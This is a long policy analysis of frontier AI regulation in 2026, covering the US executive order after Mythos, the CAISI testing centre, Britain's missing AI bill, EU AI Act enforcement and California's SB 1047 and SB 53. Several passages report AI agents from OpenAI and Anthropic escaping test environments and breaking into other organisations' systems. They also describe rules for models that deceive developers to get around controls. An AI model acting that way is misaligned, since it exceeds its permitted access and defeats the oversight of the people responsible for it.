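### The proposal for clearance before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms.

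By early May, according to the National Law Review, the press was reporting that the White House might require government clearance before companies could release certain models. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed on Fox Business that officials were studying an order. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted him as saying that companies would release future models once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. The same rule for AI would have been pre-release approval, the strongest of the five powers. It would also have given CAISI more work, as Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) pointed out.

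Requiring government clearance before a model's release had little support. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) described Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the faction that saw Mythos as a national security emergency, but officials could want the government to see a model early without wanting a veto over its release. Even Hassett, the proposal's most visible advocate, had said only that officials were "studying, possibly" an order, and Wiles reportedly played down his remarks inside the administration.

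The opposition was better organised. David Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. He argued that Chinese and other models would have similar cyber abilities within six months, so the government should harden American systems instead of restricting American companies. He also worried that voluntary reviews would one day become compulsory. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the free-market think tank AEI, objected that AI models are not drugs. A drug trial tests one substance for a stated use, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a regulator would find it harder to decide what the company had to prove.

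The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that officials could use approval to punish companies they disliked, a particular danger with a product that generates speech. The worry was plausible because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A statute could reduce the danger by requiring published criteria and a right of appeal, but an executive order offers weaker protection. The president may also have lacked the legal power to require approval. The consultancy EY thought compulsory approval would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government was setting terms for its own purchases.

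A draft order that leaked in May no longer included clearance. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models 90 days before launch, and licensing was expressly ruled out. The White House invited executives to a signing on May 21, then cancelled it at the last minute. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to Trump between the previous evening and that morning, according to Washington Post reporting that Görgen cites. His article is an opinion piece, and nobody outside those calls knows how much each one mattered. But CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* also attributed the cancellation partly to opposition from technology executives. Only the president has to sign an executive order, so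 an opponent who can reach him does not have to persuade anyone else. The draft no longer contained an FDA for AI, so the calls did not defeat that proposal.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Because this period comes before the partners' early access, it may not come immediately before the public release.

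| | Order 14110 (2023) | Hassett's idea (May 2026) | Leaked draft (May 2026) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Report training and test results | Prove the model safe | None | None |
| Early government access | No general right to the model | Not specified | 90 days, voluntary | Up to 30 days, voluntary |
| Power to block a release | No | Yes | No | No |
| Main agency | Commerce | Not specified | NSA | NSA, with Treasury and Homeland Security |

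JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for leaving companies free to release powerful models. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI.

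Ten days later the administration imposed its export-control ban on Mythos and another Anthropic model. The executive branch could therefore use an existing law to interrupt a model's release, although it had just disclaimed any licensing power. Export law let it restrict who received the technology but did not provide a general procedure for proving a model safe.

### CAISI after the order

The June order changed which officials had influence over testing. It gave Commerce, CAISI's parent department, only a consulting role. Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The White House had already made CAISI remove the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft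 and xAI. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

OpenAI defended the center and asked for it to get more resources. The company may have valued the staff's expertise, or it may have preferred a familiar civilian tester over security officials who might delay its products. Either motive would explain the lobbying, so the lobbying isn't evidence for one over the other.

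CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. In the autumn, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November the head of NIST was also running the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

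Critics feared political interference with the center's findings, while others thought proximity to Trump might bring it money and attention. The center had not stopped work altogether. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the center wrote with two security agencies for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls. Security advocates had gained most from the year's changes. The light-touch coalition had kept testing voluntary, and outside researchers had lost access to published results.

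### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By late October 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create those rules. In Tsebelis's terms, a single-party majority government is the only veto player in Britain, so ministers' own preferences mainly explain the lack of a bill.

The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, first to align with the Trump administration and then to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a committee witness called the government's public position on AI "uncritical and deregulatory" and repeated a rumour that the consultation had been delayed again. Ministers had put their effort into a plan to increase the use of AI. They also had reason to avoid a dispute with Washington,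 since Britain depends on foreign companies for the most capable models.

Ministers could also say that Britain already had regulators. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), though none is dedicated to it. Regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, that new legal powers would not be enough without money and closer cooperation. That is a fair warning about any new law, but it leaves open who should examine a frontier model before hospitals or banks use it.

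On September 14, 2026, the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its concern with human rights put it closer to the present-harms coalition than to the people who had built the testing institute. The government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

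Supporters of regulation turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Lord Tarassenko proposed giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator, which the government opposed, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. On October 12, Narayan promised to explore changes to the bill. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

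A week later the government went further with an amendment on AI cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dated the amendment to October 19 and said that secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an act, would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a government clause, probably the same measure, that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise refusal. The clause would apply to a developer if an essential service, such as an energy company, relied on its model.

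Smith objected that Parliament would have only one real opportunity to examine the clause, on October 26. Her objection has some merit, because a power drafted for cyber security could become Britain's main means of controlling AI developers without a debate on whether it should. But the clause would not create the frontier AI regulator Labour had seemed to promise, and it depends more on how organisations use a model than on how dangerous the model is.

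### Voluntary access or a statute

The best argument for voluntary access is that it produced working institutes within months. Hogarth could recruit specialists in the time it would have taken to draft a bill, and staff could change their tests whenever the models changed. A legal threshold such as 10^26 operations can go out of date before the legislature amends it. Developers may also show testers more when the results cannot lead to a fine. Both American presidents' administrations obtained agreements, which suggests that companies see some benefit in them but does not show that they would be as open with a body that could stop a release.

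The case for a statute is that executive decisions are easy to reverse. Trump ended the reporting duty in a day, and officials later stopped CAISI's public reports without a vote in Congress. A statute could require developers to provide access and the institute to publish its findings. A president who disliked either rule would have to persuade Congress to change it or risk a lawsuit for ignoring it. Several bills in Congress would establish CAISI in law.

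Legal permanence doesn't guarantee competence, though. Congress could write the center into law and leave it with $10 million a year, and opponents whose votes were needed could ask for the kind of awkward procedures Moe described. A British statute also couldn't fully secure access to American models. If Britain required a developer to submit a model and the United States forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law or withdraw the model from Britain.

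Smith also argues that regulation would delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot have caused its 7%. If AI regulation explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, which is doubtful, its effect would be four percentage points.

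The two approaches can also be combined. A law could settle whether developers must give access and whether the institute must publish, and leave the choice of tests to the institute's staff. This would keep much of the flexibility that made the institutes useful, but developers might become more reluctant to share anything the law did not require.

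## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models and its AI Office

The European Union chose to regulate by statute, and its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand access to a developer's model, order changes to it and take it off the European market. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. But the Commission could not enforce that chapter until August 2026, and by early December it had used only the mildest of its powers.

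### Who has to agree to a European law

The Commission, the EU's executive, is the only body that can propose most EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, must then adopt the same text. They usually negotiate that text with the Commission in private meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council can each block a law, which makes them veto players in Tsebelis's sense, but the Commission writes the draft they start from.

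The Council seldom needs unanimity. A law like the AI Act passes if at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. To block it, opponents need at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy have roughly 15%, 19% and 13%, or 47% together. In 2023 they had more than enough of the population to block the Act but needed one more government.

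### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. In December 2022 the Council agreed on a text that left most of the duties for such models to a later Commission measure.

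Parliament voted in June 2023 for stricter rules, which would have required every developer of a "foundation model", large or small, to assess and reduce foreseeable risks and register the model in an EU database. American companies had lobbied hard against strict duties. According to *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (王, 2025), a Peking University undergraduate thesis that traces the negotiations, legislators made no substantial concession to these companies before the vote.

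Two European start-ups, Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, then also lobbied their own governments, which raised their case in the Council. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models to self-regulation.

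According to the thesis, small firms succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed because they had a route into the Council through their home governments, officials found their technical claims more credible, and they shared the EU's wish to depend less on foreign technology. This is plausible, but the French and German governments had their own reasons to protect a national AI company, so it is unclear from the sequence of events how much the lobbying added. An earlier study by Ronit Justo-Hanani, which 王 summarises, traced the EU's digital reforms from 2017 and found that competing economic interests, the EU's institutional structure and domestic preferences shaped them together. She published it in 2022, before the main dispute over general-purpose models, but the events of 2023 fit all three factors.

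The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models as having it.

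| Feature | Who wanted it | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for every general-purpose model | Parliament and copyright holders | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Duties to assess and reduce risk | Parliament, for all foundation models | The same kind of duty, but only for models with systemic risk |
| Codes in place of statutory duties | France, Germany and Italy | A voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance |
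| Fines for model providers | Parliament; the three governments wanted none at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| An independent EU body | Parliament | An office inside the Commission |

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. At the rates Bengio and colleagues gave for spending and chips, the computation used to train the largest models grows 4.2-fold a year, so the tenfold difference amounts to about 19 months of growth. A start-up below the European threshold in 2023 could therefore cross it fairly soon, unless the Commission used its power to raise the threshold.

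Parliament likely accepted this because it had started from a proposal with no rules for these models, so even a narrow chapter was an improvement. The three governments did not need the chapter, but it was part of a much larger law that most of the Council wanted. To block that law, they would have had to find a fourth government and take the blame. Everyone also had a reason to finish before the European elections in June 2024. This explanation is an inference from the voting rules, since the trilogues took place in private.

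### An office inside the Commission

Parliament had asked for an AI Office with its own legal personality, but the Commission set one up within its technology department in early 2024. This let the office use the Commission's lawyers and draw on its long experience of fining companies. But the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with Washington, so the office supervises American developers while the Commission seeks other things from the American government.

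Once the office suspects a breach, its powers escalate:

1. It requests information. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.
3. It can order the provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
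4. It can open proceedings that end in a fine.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets unusually intrusive rules for evaluations. Officials may demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. They can ask for more access than the provider gives its own employees, and can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert had with a provider in the previous twelve months.

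The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it makes a preliminary finding of a breach. This power is closer to a veto over releases than anything in Britain or the United States, but developers do not need permission to launch, and the Commission has to find the problem first. In return, companies get procedural rights of the kind Moe described, including at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine them.

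The fixed €15 million cap matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that point 3% of turnover is the larger sum. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, although officials can set a much lower figure.

Sixty outside experts sit on a Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, suggests ways to test models and can alert it to systemic risks. No country may have more than three members. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio as a member, and most of the others work at universities. The catastrophic-risk coalition thus has a formal channel to the regulator, although the panel can only advise.

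The expert panel was supposed to matter most in its first year. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, twelve months before the Commission could enforce them, and the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in between, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the Commission did not announce the members until June 1, 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, European Commission, 2026), so the panel apparently had no members for about ten of those twelve months.

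### The Code of Practice

The Act left many details to be settled later. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, calls its contents "very procedural" and open-ended, because regulators could not know in advance which risks would matter. A duty to "assess and reduce systemic risk" does not specify which tests a company must run or when it must stop a release. The Commission asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice that would fill in these details. Developers, researchers and civil-society groups could comment, which gave those who had lost arguments in 2023 another chance to make them.

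The experts published the final Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its treatment of discrimination changed most clearly during drafting. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The final list omits it and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide whether these qualify. As with Britain's testing institute, the catastrophic-risk coalition kept its priorities while the present-harms coalition lost some of its own. 王 also cites research by Francesca Palmiotto, who traced fundamental rights through the legislative process and found that the final Act protected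 them less than expected.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the law.

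Musk accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected others, including the one on copyright. This suggests that his company does not object to every burden, since it would then have signed nothing, as Meta did. But the company may have found the safety chapter easy to follow, and signing a voluntary code is a smaller concession than accepting an order from a regulator.

### The Omnibus

By mid-2025 the Commission was under pressure to delay the Act. The Trump administration objected to European rules for American technology companies, and Crum reports that similar signals from European firms and politicians led the Commission to consider a pause. Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight. The Commission also shelved a separate proposal to make it easier to hold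 AI providers liable for harm.

The resulting AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. It did not change the timetable for the general-purpose chapter. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package also bans, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Civil-rights groups gained this ban but must wait longer for the rules on hiring, credit and similar decisions.

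The AI Office seems to have gained authority. The original Act let it supervise AI systems that companies had built on their own general-purpose models. In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission asked to make that authority exclusive and extend it to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The request apparently succeeded, since Mondaq's account of the office's current remit includes both kinds of system and describes the authority as exclusive. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

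That change can suit companies as well as the Commission. A developer that sells a chatbot across Europe would probably rather deal with one regulator than with up to 27. But a single office can build expertise that a small national authority could not afford, and a company cannot easily play it off against a more lenient national regulator. However, a larger remit means more work for the same staff.

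### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. One set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor a model's use after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training content. The first requests therefore gave some attention to the concerns of both copyright holders and people worried about catastrophe.

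The summer's agent incidents soon changed the priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the companies told the Commission before they told the public. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's (2026) *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* noted that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

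The two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests for more, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it sent follow-up questions, which Uuk (2026) lists in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the answers arrived on November 24.

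In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under the general-purpose chapter.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

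The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the investigation as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape a testing environment. 王 identifies the exemptions for research and open-source models as one of the main disputes in the 2023 negotiations.

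Lawyers who read the exemption broadly say it covers these incidents. Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also warned that the rules do not apply during testing, which leaves Europeans "unprotected". Benifei's reading is harder to dismiss because he presumably has no wish to help the companies.

The Commission argues that the research exemption ends when a model causes harm outside testing. An official told Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they became applicable once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This argument has a weakness because the exemption refers to the market, and a model can cause harm in Europe without being for sale there. The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models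 to assess risks from the *development* of those models, so the Commission could argue more narrowly that an escape is evidence of a poor risk assessment. That would work best against a provider whose model was already on sale in Europe, because the research exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market.

### Staff, access and the American government

Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said in July that 38 more people were joining the office, but The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* later put the total at around 125. The outlets probably counted different groups. By any of these counts, the office is small for its task. Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, it can demand a model's weights,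 but it may have fewer people able to examine them than the institute does.

Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the office "operational independence" and more technical staff. In November a group of safety organisations, two members of Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked for the means to check those claims, including how much computation a company had used. Without such checks, a developer could in principle avoid the systemic-risk rules by reporting that a model fell below 10^25 floating-point operations.

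European law also cannot guarantee access to American models. After the US export controls of June 2026, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The Commission could threaten to keep an untested model off the market, but carrying out the threat would harm European customers because of a decision the US government made.

Trump can discourage enforcement in other ways. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a separate competition law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind their letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

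### Did industry win?

王 describes the 2023 compromise as a turn from strict, uniform regulation to weak regulation, which imposed limited duties on very few models and encouraged self-regulation for the rest. 王 is right about the retreat from strict, uniform rules, since Parliament had wanted risk duties for every foundation model and most developers escaped them. But 王 overstates the role of self-regulation, because every provider has legal duties on documentation and copyright, and the Commission has already sent formal requests about them to more than 30 companies.

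Industry was also divided. The American companies lobbied for longer and spent more, but the change coincided with the start-ups' intervention. The threshold helped smaller developers most, and the leading American labs ended up with the heaviest duties. By July 2026 the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, was criticising the EU for its "silence" about the first agent incident. Small firms had less to fear from rules for the largest models, and many buy those models and would suffer if one went wrong.

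The Act looks like a defeat for France, Germany and Italy when compared with their paper of November 2023. They had proposed codes that would initially carry no penalties, but the eventual Code is backed by fines, evaluations and the power to remove a model. Tallberg and colleagues' study of consultation responses can help show what companies and other groups asked for, but the responses predate the fight over general-purpose models.

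Later events give more support to the view that companies won concessions. The Code no longer required an assessment of discrimination, and the EU dropped the liability rules and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission kept its powers over general-purpose models despite these changes. The AI Office could reject documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered and follow up with a request backed by fines, which neither the British nor the American testing body could do.

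It is harder to judge after four months whether the powers survive in practice. The absence of a fine proves little, since the Commission must first gather evidence and hear the company, and EU competition cases often take years. An evaluation of either company's models would be a better early sign, because the office could order one without first making the case for a fine. If the Commission fines either company, that company can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which would then decide how far the research exemption reaches.

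## California, from a vetoed regulator to registered private auditors

California's legislature also tried to regulate frontier models by statute, but its bills needed Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have created a state board and required audits. In 2025 he signed a law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he signed two more that let the state approve private auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but they have not done so for more than forty years, so a governor can usually stop a bill.

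### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Early drafts put a new Frontier Model Division inside the state's Government Operations Agency. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), the division would have issued guidance and received developers' certifications that they were complying. Later amendments replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and gave enforcement to the attorney general. The board could set auditing standards and help update the definition of a covered model.

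Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as the use of a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer would have made that judgement itself. It would not have needed approval before release, and the attorney general would have had to go to court to challenge its decision. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

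The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) puts the maximum penalty for a first offence at 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and for a repeat offence at 30%. A developer that had spent $200 million on computation could have owed $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for the next. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order against the developer.

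Anthropic suggested amendments, and legislators adopted some. Late changes limited what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred, removed criminal penalties for perjury, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence cases, so a developer that took sensible precautions could defend itself even if its model caused a disaster. Some advocates complained that the bill had become a watered-down compromise. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and gave it cautious support.

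### Who supported it and who opposed it

Bengio and Hinton supported the bill. Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and thought it left developers free to choose their own tests. Anthropic argued that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away and doubted that Congress or the market would deal with it in time. Elon Musk endorsed the bill without much enthusiasm. Its organised backers included the Future of Life Institute and Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it. (In California a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it, while its author is a legislator.)

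Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz and many trade associations. They objected to rules on how companies develop models and preferred rules on harmful uses. Kohler names OpenAI among the opponents and gives its argument that national security risks, such as help with biological weapons, were a matter for the federal government. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* also reports OpenAI's opposition. At least one published table mistakenly lists the company as a supporter.

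Some opponents, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, had no frontier model to protect. Representative Zoe Lofgren thought the bill addressed hypothetical dangers when discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes were already harming people. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly also developing an AI start-up, warned that nobody would build on an open model that its developer might have to shut down. Wiener had tried to meet this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control.

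More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate tally cited by Pluribus News. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute said venture capital firms had mobilised the companies in their networks, and that polls showed broad public support for AI safety rules. Klein was lobbying for the bill, but his explanation suggests that such a count is a better measure of organisation than of public opinion. The legislature passed the bill despite the opposition, with final Senate approval on August 29, 2024.

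### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks. He mainly objected to the bill's scope, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used. A large model used for basic tasks would face strict standards even if it made no critical decisions and handled no sensitive data.

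The complaint about size has some technical merit. A threshold based on training computation can miss a model that gains its abilities in another way, as the first "reasoning" models did through additional training after the main run. But scope is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Newsom's veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a revenue test that narrows it further, and applies regardless of where a model is used.

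Newsom could answer that a narrow scope does less harm in a disclosure law because such a law doesn't promise to keep the public safe. He may also have cared more about the cost to industry than he wrote. Before the veto, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told Pluribus News that the governor would reject the bill because he saw the industry as "a crown jewel of California's economy". Kovacevich was lobbying for a veto, but he made his prediction before the decision, so it is still useful evidence of Newsom's preferences.

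### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Choosing Li gave a prominent critic of SB 1047 a role in setting the terms for whatever replaced it.

The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that legislators focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools. For example, a search engine might help someone find papers on deadly pathogens, while an advanced model might combine the information and guide that person through making a pathogen. The report also covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The group's earlier draft had argued for outside audits, drawing on the history of internet policy,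 consumer products and energy.

The report also gave Newsom some of a proposer's advantage, because legislators in 2025 started from proposals by people he had chosen.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it would act on the results and how it protects its models from theft. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

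The law requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but sets no safety standard for that framework. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the losses were catastrophic, or if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, so the office may not hear about some near misses.

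The law protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if their job is to assess or manage these risks. An earlier version also covered contractors. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law but may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

Legislators also removed or weakened other provisions before the final vote. They dropped compulsory audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Companies must now send the emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, rather than publish the assessments. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for each violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million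 is 0.005% of revenue, while the maximum in the EU is 3%. The fine is unlikely to deter such a developer, though the publicity might.

| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None | None |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
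| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Voluntary |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million for each violation | Loss of the auditor's approval or registration |

SB 53 also omitted SB 1047's checks on customers of computing clusters. It kept the plan for a public cluster, CalCompute, which gave universities and unions a reason to support the bill. Union representatives will hold three of the 14 seats on the body that plans the cluster.

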